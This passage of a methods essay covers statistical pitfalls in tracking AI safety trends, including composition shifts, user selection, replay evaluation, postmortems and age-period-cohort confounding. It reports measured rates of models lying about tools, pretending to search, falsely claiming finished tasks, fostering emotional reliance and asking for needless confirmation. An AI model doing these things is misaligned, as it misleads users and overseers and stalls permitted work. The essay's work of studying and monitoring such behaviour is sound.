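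The slope includes the effects of everything that changed as users' accounts aged, including new model versions and new classifiers. To separate these from the effect of experience, researchers need to compare users who reached the same account age on different dates.

Following users also works best when a user can have several events. If the developer in the opening example had issued warnings instead of closing accounts, and the warnings had had no effect, the monthly rate would have stayed at 2.9%. Repeated events also show directly how much users differ. Of the 290 accounts with a misuse in month 1, 200 are high-risk, so 14.1% of the 290 would misuse the model in month 2, compared with 2.6% of the 9,710 accounts with no misuse in month 1.

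A gap like this does not prove that the accounts differed from the start. Getting away with misuse once could encourage a person to try again, and a warning could discourage them. Comparing the same users before and after a first event can help separate these explanations, and so can randomly choosing which minor violations get a warning. When misuse is too serious to leave accounts open, a developer may be able to count milder events that don't lead to a ban, such as refused requests. However, the trend in refused requests may differ from the trend in serious misuse.

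### When each user has only one event

If observation ends at the first event, the data can't show whether users became safer or the riskier ones left. Compare two explanations of the table that opened this section:

- **Selection:** 10% of accounts always have a hazard of 20%, and 90% always have a hazard of 1%.
- **True decline:** all accounts are identical, and each one's hazard falls from 2.9% in month 1 to 1.2% in month 13, following the last column of the table.

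Selection and true decline predict the same number of first misuses in every month, so even unlimited data on first misuses would fit them equally well. Their predictions differ for the 290 accounts the developer closed in month 1. If the developer reopened those accounts for month 13, selection predicts that 14.1% would misuse the model that month, and true decline predicts 1.2%. The data contain no observations of accounts after a first misuse, because each account left the data at that point.

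Within-user regression can't distinguish the two explanations, because it would show a steep increase in misuse with account age under both. The developer closes accounts after a misuse, so each account with an event has a run of clean months and then a misuse in its last month.

An analyst can get an answer by adding assumptions. If h(t) is constant and frailty follows a gamma distribution, how fast the group's hazard falls determines θ. But assuming a constant h(t) rules out a true decline in advance. Vaupel and Yashin show that if other studies have established the hazards of the two groups, the times of first events are enough to estimate how many people started in each group. A developer might get such hazards from a period when it warned users instead of banning them.

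A measured characteristic can also help detect depletion. Suppose accounts that pay with prepaid cards start with three times the hazard of other accounts. If that ratio shrinks toward 1 as accounts age, depletion may be the cause, because the riskiest prepaid accounts leave fastest. The shrinkage is evidence of depletion only if the true ratio stays constant for each account. The hormone trial shows how a ratio can shrink for other reasons.

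## Changes in the mix of users and tasks

Even if no user leaves, a developer's overall flag rate can change because people start using the model for different things. This is a composition shift. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of personal conversations and 0.1% of coding conversations, and that personal use grows between January and June:

| | Personal share | Coding share | Overall flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
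| January | 10% | 90% | 0.29% |
| June | 30% | 70% | 0.67% |

The overall rate more than doubles, although the model handles each kind of conversation exactly as before.

### Holding the mix fixed

Direct standardization recomputes every month's rate with the same weights:

standardized rate in month t = Σ s_g × r_gt, added over all tasks g

Here r_gt is the flag rate for task g in month t, and s_g is that task's share in a standard mix. With January's mix as the standard, the rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29% in both months.

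The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a related method in 1955. It splits the change in an overall rate into two parts:

change = Σ (r₂ − r₁) × (w₁ + w₂)/2 + Σ (w₂ − w₁) × (r₁ + r₂)/2

Each task has a flag rate r and a share of traffic w, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two periods. The first sum is the rate effect and the second is the composition effect. Between January and June the rate effect is zero, and the composition effect is 0.2 × 2% − 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.38 percentage points, which is the whole increase.

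A change in mix can also hide a real change in behavior. Suppose that by December personal use has fallen back to 10%, while the flag rate has doubled for both tasks, to 4% and 0.2%. The overall rate is now 0.58%, down from 0.67% in June. The decomposition, in percentage points, is:

| | Rate effect | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Coding | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Total | +0.48 | −0.57 |

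Only the totals in the last column are easy to interpret. Coding replaced riskier conversations, but its +0.03 makes it look as if more coding had raised the flag rate.

*Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) points out that the rate effect equals the difference between two standardized rates when the standard is the average of the two mixes. With 20% personal use, the standardized rate rises by 0.48 percentage points, from 0.48% to 0.96%.

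Other versions divide the same change differently. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses a three-part version for its main results, with a separate interaction term for changes in rates and mix that happen together. Applied to the change from June to December, it gives a rate effect of +0.67, a composition effect of −0.38 and an interaction of −0.38. Analysts who prefer ratios can use a multiplicative form, one of several that *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) describes. In that form, December's overall rate is 0.87 times June's, the product of a factor of 2.0 for behavior and a factor of 0.43 for the mix.

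The choice of standard mix matters most when the flag rates for different tasks move in opposite directions. If the rate for personal conversations falls from 2% to 1.5% while the rate for coding rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the standardized rate rises from 0.29% to 0.33% with January's mix and falls from 0.67% to 0.59% with June's. Both results are valid, so a developer should publish the rate for each task as well as the standardized rate.

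Rates for rare tasks are also noisy. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) applies Kitagawa's formula to the AI models that scientists use and redraws its sample of papers 2,000 times to get a range for each effect. For telemetry, redrawing whole users would be better than redrawing single conversations, because one person can produce many flags.

### Choosing the categories

Standardization corrects only for shifts between the categories it uses. Suppose that 80% of personal conversations are about hobbies, with a flag rate of 0.5%, and 20% are about relationships, with a flag rate of 8%. The overall personal flag rate is then 2%, as in the example. If relationships grow to 40% of personal conversations, the rate rises to 3.5%, and an analyst with only two categories would mistake the increase for a change in the model.

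The categories also must not depend on the model's behavior. If a new model tends to turn coding sessions into conversations about the user's feelings, a classifier that reads the whole conversation will label those sessions personal. Standardization would then count part of the model's change as a change in what users wanted. Classifying by the user's first message avoids this.

A new task has no earlier flag rate to compare with. When a developer launches an agent that can edit files, for example, the analyst has to report that agent's flags separately until there are two periods of data.

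### Disempowerment in rated Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a trend for which the mix of conversations matters greatly. They looked for "disempowerment potential", or signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or that the user is handing moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. In one common pattern, a user asks Claude to write messages to a romantic partner and sends them unchanged.

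In a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. If five percentage points of traffic moved from software development to relationships and lifestyle, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.35 percentage points, even if the model's behavior did not change.

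For the trend over time, the researchers used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. They sampled more than 500,000, spread across the months from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, and applied the same classifiers to all of them. They found that:

- Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though the rate stayed below 10%.
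- "Amplifying factors", such as a user's emotional attachment to Claude or a personal crisis, also became more common.
- Signs that users had acted on false beliefs, or regretted something they did on Claude's advice, increased in the summer and then declined at the end of the period.
- The six domains with the most disempowerment potential all grew as a share of rated conversations.
- Disempowerment potential also became more common within those domains.

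The last finding rules out a shift toward riskier domains as the only cause, because the rate within each domain would then have stayed flat.

The finding doesn't show how much of the increase came from the shift. Kitagawa's formula could estimate that, but its shares must add up to 100%, and in this study one conversation can belong to several domains. In the December sample, the five most common domains add up to about 135%. To use the formula, the researchers would first need to give each conversation a single main domain or treat each combination of domains as a separate category. The mix within a domain could also have changed, for example if conversations about relationships used to be mostly about gifts and are now mostly about breakups.

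Sharma and colleagues consider several other explanations. The increase began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for several months, whereas they would expect a release to cause an immediate step. User vulnerability rose substantially in the data, which could mean that:

- users' lives had become harder, which the researchers think unlikely because they see no reason for a steady trend in the whole population
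- users had become more willing to tell Claude about their problems
- more vulnerable people had started to rate conversations

A new model could also contribute indirectly by changing who uses Claude, who rates it and how they behave. The researchers think the increase probably has several causes and don't attribute it to any one of them. Anthropic likewise says in its summary of the study that it can't pinpoint the reason.

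Changes in who gives ratings could produce the increase even within a domain. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 relationship conversations have disempowerment potential. If users rate 2% of all conversations, the sample contains 10 with disempowerment potential and 190 without, so the measured rate is 5%. Now suppose the model makes fewer basic mistakes, so users have less to complain about and rate only 1% of the conversations without disempowerment potential. The sample then contains 10 with disempowerment potential and 95 without, and the measured rate rises to 9.5%, although the rate across all conversations is still 5%. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility.

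Researchers could test this explanation by looking only at conversations with a thumbs up. Complaints about basic failures are mostly thumbs down, so if their decline explains the trend, disempowerment potential should have increased much less among the thumbs-up ratings. Comparing the December sample with rated conversations from the same week would also show how much the ratings exaggerate the problem, and repeating the comparison a year later would show whether that exaggeration had changed.

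Greater openness among users is harder to test for. A user who once asked only how to word a text to an ex-partner may now add that they haven't slept since the breakup. The person and the domain are the same, but the classifier now has evidence of vulnerability. The model also has more reason to respond with care, so its task may really have changed, even if the user's situation is no worse. Running the old and new models on the same stored conversations would separate the effect of the model from the effect of what users tell it.

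### The longest turns in Claude Code

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, discussed earlier, also tracks how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It declined somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February.

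Very high percentiles are sensitive to small changes in mix. Suppose ordinary turns have a median of 45 seconds and almost never last 20 minutes, while turns in long, unattended projects last 20 minutes on average. If both follow exponential distributions, the results are:

| | Share of turns in long projects | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Turns over 25 minutes, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
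| At the start | 0.3% | 45 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 22 minutes | 86 |
| Long projects become more common | 1% | 46 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 46 minutes | 287 |
| Total turns double, and all the added ones are ordinary | 0.5% | 45 seconds | 5.5 minutes | 32 minutes | 143 |

When long projects supply 1% of turns, the longest 0.1% of all turns are the longest tenth of long-project turns. If that share drops to 0.5%, the longest 0.1% are the longest fifth of long-project turns, so the 99.9th percentile is lower. In the last row, it falls by 14 minutes even though existing users have just as many long turns as before.

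Anthropic offers a similar explanation for the decline, and adds that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. It also notes that the earlier rise was smooth across model releases, and concludes that better models were not the only cause. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool with bigger tasks. That could explain the smooth rise, but so could a gradual increase in the share of users who run long projects. According to the newsletter Latent Space, turn durations rose again when Opus 4.6 came out. The model could have caused this increase, or people could have saved their most ambitious projects for it.

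The share of turns over 25 minutes is easier to analyze than a percentile because it is a rate, and Kitagawa's formula applies directly to rates. To use a percentile instead, an analyst can weight the turns to match October's mix of users and tasks, then calculate the percentile from the weighted data. If the weighted percentile also fell after mid-January, an influx of new users would not fully explain the decline.

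### Fixed prompts

Sending a model the same prompts every month removes any effect of changing users. In the best-known early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

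The first version of the study used only prime numbers, so the right answer was always "prime". Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". That change looks like a collapse in ability if the test contains only primes, but would look like a great improvement if it contained only composites. The mix of questions in a test can therefore distort a result just as the mix of tasks in telemetry can.

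The figures above come from the revised study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. The critics were right about June, when GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite and scored close to chance. But the March version scored 84%, so it wasn't always guessing "prime", which would have scored 50%.

The results probably disagree because the two sets of composites differ in difficulty. Normal Tech left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than half of those are even. The March version could reject an even number from its last digit, as one published transcript shows.

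GPT-4's behavior did change between March and June. When Chen and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, its average answer to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to four. Asking for reasoning raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June. Normal Tech accepts that behavior changed but argues that the study is not evidence of lost capability, since a model can have an ability that a particular prompt fails to bring out. It also objects to the original coding test, which checked whether an answer would run unedited and so penalized GPT-4 for adding helpful text around the code. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was hard to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

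Newer systems use fixed prompts to detect any change in a model, without judging whether it is an improvement. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent requests to 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities each model gave to its first output token. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. When the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes, two replied that they could not share details.

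*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) extends this kind of monitoring to providers that don't reveal probabilities. It searches for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two or more next words, because even a slight change to the model will alter how often it picks each word. These prompts have to be found separately for each endpoint. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one set of prompts for all models, with a statistical test that lets researchers check the results continuously and stop whenever they have enough evidence.

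Fixed prompts become less useful as people's use of AI changes. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, measured this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They had five recent OpenAI models write a new final answer to each of about 100,000 of these conversations. They compared the rates of undesirable behavior in these answers with the rates in OpenAI's production conversations with real users.

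The old conversations predicted real rates to within a factor of about three on average for three of the GPT-5 models. The errors were about 37 times larger for behaviors connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task or lying about tools. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. A test set from 2023 can therefore still show whether a model's behavior in ordinary chat has changed, but it can show little about behavior on long tasks that few people gave to a chatbot then.

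### Replaying recent conversations

Developers can avoid this aging by using fresh conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next answer. A grading model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models.

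Replay can help separate a change in the model from a change in its users. These are rates per 100,000 answers for four of the behaviors:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in real use | GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
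| Using a search tool as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two columns of figures use conversations from the same deployment, so a difference between them suggests a change in the model rather than in its users. On conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, GPT-5.4 lied about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2 and asked for needless confirmation half as often.

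For emotional reliance, replay predicted a small decrease, but the rate in real use rose 2.5-fold. More people may have brought emotional problems to GPT-5.4, or the replay may have differed from real use in some other way. To tell which, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any gap between that replay and real use must come from the replay setup, because the model and the conversations are the same. They found that the setup caused most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold error for the calculator trick. Without setup errors, the largest error for any behavior would have been about 2.5-fold. The gap for emotional reliance is threefold, so changed conversations can't explain all of it.

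Overall, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, partly because many rates hardly changed. But its predictions were more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold.

In the same study, the rate of the typical behavior varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Even so, someone who compares the week before a release with the week after can easily mistake a change in traffic for a change in the model. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, but for a long-term trend this brings back the original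 problem, because each new sample has a different mix of users and tasks.

A developer can avoid this problem by linking comparisons, as statisticians do for price indexes. At each release, it runs the old and new models on the same fresh sample and records the ratio of the new model's misbehavior rate to the old model's. If misbehavior rises by 20% at one release and falls by 10% at the next, the combined ratio is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, an increase of 8%. The developer must keep each old model available until its successor is ready, and small errors in the ratios build up over many releases.

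Replay tests one answer at a time, so it doesn't show how users react to a new model over a whole conversation. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model, whose tone the new one may imitate. OpenAI's main samples exclude business customers, API traffic, conversations with attachments, and people who don't allow their data to be used to improve models, so the results may not apply to them.

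Agents are the hardest case because their behavior depends on files and online services that may have changed since the original session. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate tool responses. At first, a model asked to identify the real session in a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

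### Faults that affect a few users badly

A change in the mix of users or tasks can make a stable model seem to change. Averages can also hide a real change if it affects only part of the traffic, as happened to Anthropic in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse. Starting on 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were shared among servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

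Suppose the right servers give a good answer 90% of the time and the wrong ones 50%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate of good answers falls from 90% to 89.7%. A test with 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so it would probably miss this drop. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the rate falls to 83.6%, which the same test should detect if someone runs it during that hour.

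The harm to individual users depends on how the bad requests are distributed. If 1,000 users make 50 requests each, 0.8% of the total is 400 requests:

| How the 400 bad requests are distributed | Users affected | Typical experience of an affected user |
|---|---|---|
| At random | About 330 | One bad request out of 50 |
| All to the same users | 8 | Every request is bad |

The actual bug combined the two patterns. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had a much worse experience because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. The average over all requests is the same in both rows of the table, but a chart of how many users had several bad answers in a day would show the difference.

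Anthropic says its tests failed to capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three bugs also had different symptoms on different platforms. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. Standardizing by task would not have exposed this error, because whether a request was affected depended on its server and platform. A developer should record both for every request so that it can compare groups of servers on the same tasks. Anthropic's remedies include making its tests more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

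A similar problem arose in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three separate changes:

| In effect | Change | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default setting for how long Claude reasons | Users who kept the default |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | Sessions left idle for more than an hour |
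| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to write shorter answers | Sessions with three recent models |

Each change affected different sessions at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. At first, the company did not reproduce the problems in its tests. None of the changes affected the API, so an outside researcher who sent fixed prompts through it every day would have found nothing wrong. To detect the second change, a tester would have had to use Claude Code itself, leave a session idle for more than an hour, and then resume it.

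## Separating account age, calendar date and sign-up cohort

After accounting for changes in tasks, a developer may still find a trend it can't explain. The product may have changed over time, people may behave differently as they gain experience, or recent customers may differ from early ones. Each explanation has its own clock, but the clocks are not independent:

account age = calendar date − sign-up date

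Two accounts that reach the same age on different dates must have signed up at different times. No comparison can therefore vary only one of account age, calendar date and sign-up cohort. Demographers call this the age-period-cohort identification problem, where "period" means calendar date.

### Two explanations of one table

Here are invented flags per 1,000 conversations:

| Account age | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
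|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 1 year | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 years | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Two opposite explanations fit all nine numbers exactly. The figures are changes in the flag rate per year on each clock:

| Explanation | Account age | Calendar date | Sign-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is getting worse, and users become safer with experience | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| The model is improving, but users become riskier with experience and each year's new customers are riskier than the last | +2 | −1 | +3 |

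For new accounts in 2026, the first explanation gives 10 + 2 × 2 = 14. The second gives 10 − 2 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 14.

The general form is

rate = μ + α · age + π · date + γ · sign-up date

where μ is a constant and α, π and γ are the three slopes. Since age − date + sign-up date is always zero, an analyst can add any multiple v of it without changing the rate:

rate = μ + (α + v) · age + (π − v) · date + (γ + v) · sign-up date

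Setting v = 3 in the first explanation gives the second. Fosse and Winship (2019) point out in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* that larger samples can't solve this problem, because every value of v gives the same predictions.

The data do determine some combinations of slopes:

| Comparison | What it measures | Change per year in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the accounts opened in one year | α + π | +1 |
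| Compare accounts of the same age in successive years | π + γ | +2 |
| Compare older accounts with newer ones on one date | α − γ | −1 |

A developer could publish any of these as a trend in safety, but each mixes two slopes. A second review, *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019), warns that following the same people does not avoid the problem, because they age as the calendar advances.

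We can also estimate bends and sudden breaks from the data, because adding a straight line to a curve can't create or remove them. *APC curvature plots* (2019) calls this part of each effect its "curvature". Suppose the flag rate rises by 1 every month at every account age, except in July, when it rises by 5. The extra 4 must come from something that happened that month, such as a new model or classifier. But the steady rise of 1 a month could still come from account age, calendar date or sign-up cohort. A sudden change at a release is therefore much easier to attribute than slow drift.

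### Sign-up cohorts in ChatGPT data

OpenAI's September 2025 study of ChatGPT use is a rare public source of trends by sign-up cohort, though it leaves out banned users and several other groups. In it, Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, while non-work messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion a day.

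Newer cohorts had a higher share of non-work messages than older ones, so new users could have raised the overall share. But the share also rose within every cohort, and among people who had joined by mid-2024 it stayed close to the share for all users. The researchers conclude that most of the shift came from changes within cohorts. This is well supported, because new arrivals can't change the share among people who had already joined.

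A rise within a cohort measures α + π, so it does not show why those people changed. They may have found more personal uses with experience, or ChatGPT may have become more useful for personal questions. Some may also have moved their work to accounts their employers pay for, which the study doesn't cover. In a later report on its consumer data, OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that such data probably underrepresent work use at companies.

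Daily messages per weekly active user also rose within every cohort, and earlier cohorts consistently sent more than later ones. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the rise to better models and to users slowly finding new uses for existing abilities. Model improvement is a calendar-date effect and discovery is an account-age effect, and the cohort curves can't show how much each contributed.

The average per weekly active user also leaves out everyone who did not use ChatGPT that week. As in the earlier example of Claude Code users, it can rise because lighter users leave, even if nobody sends more messages.

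In the study's data, the first cohort's total message count fell somewhat during 2023, began to grow again in late 2024, and by mid-2025 was higher than ever. Departures can't raise a fixed cohort's total, so the later growth must reflect more use by people in that cohort. Because the total fell in 2023, any rise in messages per active user that year must have come with a loss of active users.

Comparing when use turned upward in each cohort could help explain the growth. A change in the product is a likely cause if every cohort turned upward in late 2024, but users' experience is more likely if each cohort did so about two years after joining. The share of messages about images and other media spiked in April 2025, plausibly because ChatGPT had gained new image-generation features. An analyst could check whether the spike also appears among people who had joined earlier, to rule out an influx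 of new users who came for the images.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than they did at first. The sample covers accounts opened from 15 October 2025 to 1 May 2026 and tracks activity through 31 May, so only accounts opened by about the end of November could have reached six months. These accounts were all new in late 2025 and six months old in spring 2026, so newer models or seasonal habits could have caused the increase, rather than users' growing experience with ChatGPT. If the average also leaves out people who stopped using ChatGPT, it has the same problem as messages per active user.

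OpenAI also reports that the number of distinct tasks users had tried doubled over the six months. This is a running total, so it can't fall, and it tends to rise even if a person's habits stay the same. Someone who asks about gifts every December and taxes every April will add a task between December and April without using ChatGPT more broadly than before.

### What each statistical solution assumes

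The simplest solution is to assume that one clock has no effect. For the invented flag rates, this gives three different answers:

| Assumption | Account age | Calendar date | Sign-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up date has no effect | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Account age has no effect | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Calendar date has no effect | +1 | 0 | +2 |

All three fit the data perfectly. Fosse and Winship say that by far the most common approach is to leave out account age, calendar date or sign-up cohort, often without mentioning the problem. This assumes that the omitted variable has no effect. The assumption is partly testable, because bends or breaks in the variable's effect would contradict it. Even without bends or breaks, the variable could still have a straight-line effect.

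A less obvious version sets two neighboring groups equal, for example by assuming that accounts behave the same at one year old as at two. Even this small-seeming assumption fixes all three slopes. In the example, it is the same as assuming that account age has no effect.

Some methods make the choice automatically. The **intrinsic estimator** picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared effects. A simple version that uses only the three slopes gives 0 for account age, +1 for calendar date and +1 for sign-up date. Nothing about users or models makes the smallest effects the right ones, and the estimate can change with the number of periods in the data. **Hierarchical models**, which treat date and cohort effects as random variation around an average, usually put the sign-up slope near zero. In this example, that would imply that the model is getting worse by 2 flags a year.

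**Bounds** replace an exact assumption with a range. Since α + π = 1 and π + γ = 2 in the example,

π = 1 − α and γ = 1 + α

If users do not become riskier with experience, α is at most zero and the model is getting worse by at least 1 flag a year. If α could be anywhere from −1 to +0.5, then π is between 0.5 and 2. The conclusion that the model is getting worse fails only if experience adds at least 1 flag a year. Publishing that threshold would let readers who disagree about α judge the claim for themselves.

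Assumptions about the shape of a curve can also bound its slope, because the data determine how the curve bends. If the bends alone would make risk drop by 2 from one age to the next, but risk never falls with age, the age slope must be at least 2 per step to cancel the drop.

Fosse and Winship used this approach on homicide arrests among US men from 1980 to 2012. They first assumed that arrest rates rise with age until the early twenties and then fall. This put the slope across birth cohorts between about −1.5 and +1.4, so it could have been negative or positive. They then also assumed that the crack cocaine epidemic kept homicide from falling steadily between the early 1980s and early 1990s. This narrowed the range to about −1.5 to −0.7, which means that men born later had lower rates.

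Criminologists have studied the relation between age and crime for decades, but nobody has comparable evidence about account age and misuse. A developer could reasonably assume that misuse falls as accounts age, since people may learn to use a model responsibly, or that it rises, since they may learn to get around its safeguards. Bounds on the effects of account age, calendar date and cohort depend on such assumptions, which have to be justified by outside knowledge because the same data can't confirm them.

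An analyst can replace account age, calendar date or sign-up cohort with **measured causes** of its effect. Farkas (1977) used the unemployment rate in place of calendar year in a study of women's employment. A developer could replace calendar date with the model version, classifier version and season. This works only if these variables capture every way in which the date affects the flag rate. Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017), in *An assessment and extension of the mechanism-based approach*, add that the statistical model for each causal path must also be correct.

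If the flag rate still jumps on certain dates after the analyst accounts for version, classifier and season, the analysis is missing a cause. A missing cause that changes in a straight line, such as a gradual spread of jailbreak advice, would not produce these jumps. The method also fails if a measured cause rises in a straight line with the date. For example, if a developer releases a version every January and moves everyone to it at once, the analyst can't separate the effect of version from the effect of year. The method works better when customers use different versions on the same date, but customers who choose their own version may differ in other ways.

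### Two models in the same week

Randomly assigning people to the old or new model in the same week gives the two groups, on average, the same account ages and sign-up dates. The news and the classifier are also the same for both groups.

In December 2023, Jahani, Manning and colleagues assigned 1,893 people to one of three OpenAI image generators for *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024). The options were DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, and a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote prompts. Participants did not know which one they had. Each person had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image, and the best fifth earned a bonus. The researchers measured success by scoring how similar the generated images were to the target.

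DALL-E 3 users without automatic rewriting did better than DALL-E 2 users, by 0.0164 points or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the model's effect from the users', the researchers ran each group's prompts on both models. These are the gains over DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2:

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
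|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model produced 51% of the gain, and Jahani and colleagues attribute the rest to people adapting their prompts. This split depends on which change comes first. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020, and changing the model adds the other 0.0144, or 88% of the gain. Longer prompts helped mainly when the model could follow them.

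In this experiment, a developer who replayed old conversations on the new model would have missed about half the difference between the two groups. Replay could also miss changes in misuse if people write different requests once they see what a new model will do. But the experiment covers only one short session, and people may continue to adapt for months.

### Holdouts and staggered start dates

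A long-running holdout is a small random group that stays on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. Comparing it with the rest on each date removes the effects of season and news, and shows whether an early difference lasts.

Early differences can be misleading. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a Microsoft test that replaced the Outlook.com button on the msn.com home page with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers think people were clicking out of confusion, and Microsoft stopped the test early. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives a similar example, in which worse search results make people search more at first and leave later.

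A holdout can't separate what a new model does at once from what its users learn over time. Staggered start dates can. In this invented example, a developer randomly divides its accounts into four groups and moves three of them to a new model in different months. The figures are flags per 1,000 conversations:

| Group | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in January | 6 | 9 | 9 |
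| Moves in February | 10 (old model) | 8 | 8 |
| Moves in March | 10 (old model) | 12 (old model) | 7 |
| Holdout | 10 (old model) | 12 (old model) | 11 (old model) |

In March, three groups use the same new model on the same dates, with flag rates of 7, 8 and 9. The groups differ only in their experience with the model, so each month of experience adds 1 flag. The model's immediate effect is a fall of 4, the difference between the March starters and the holdout.

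A developer with data on only the January group would see that group's flag rate rise from 6 to 9 and might conclude that the new model had become 50% worse. Two of the three extra flags come from users' experience, and the third comes from whatever raised the holdout's rate from 10 to 11.

### How Google measured user learning

Google used this idea to find out whether people learn to ignore search advertisements. Showing more ads earns more money at first, but users who keep seeing poor ones may stop clicking. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that this learning is often much smaller than the immediate effect of changing the ads, so even a slight seasonal change in the immediate effect can hide it. They found it practically impossible to correct for such changes with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

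In their simplest design, one random group sees the new ads for about three months while another sees the old ones. In an added final stage, both groups see the same ads on the same dates, so any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they learned earlier.

This gives no results until the end, so each day the researchers also showed the new ads to a fresh random set of users from a large pool that normally saw the old ones. They compared these users with the group that had been seeing the new ads all along. Both groups saw the same ads that day, but only the second group had long experience of them.

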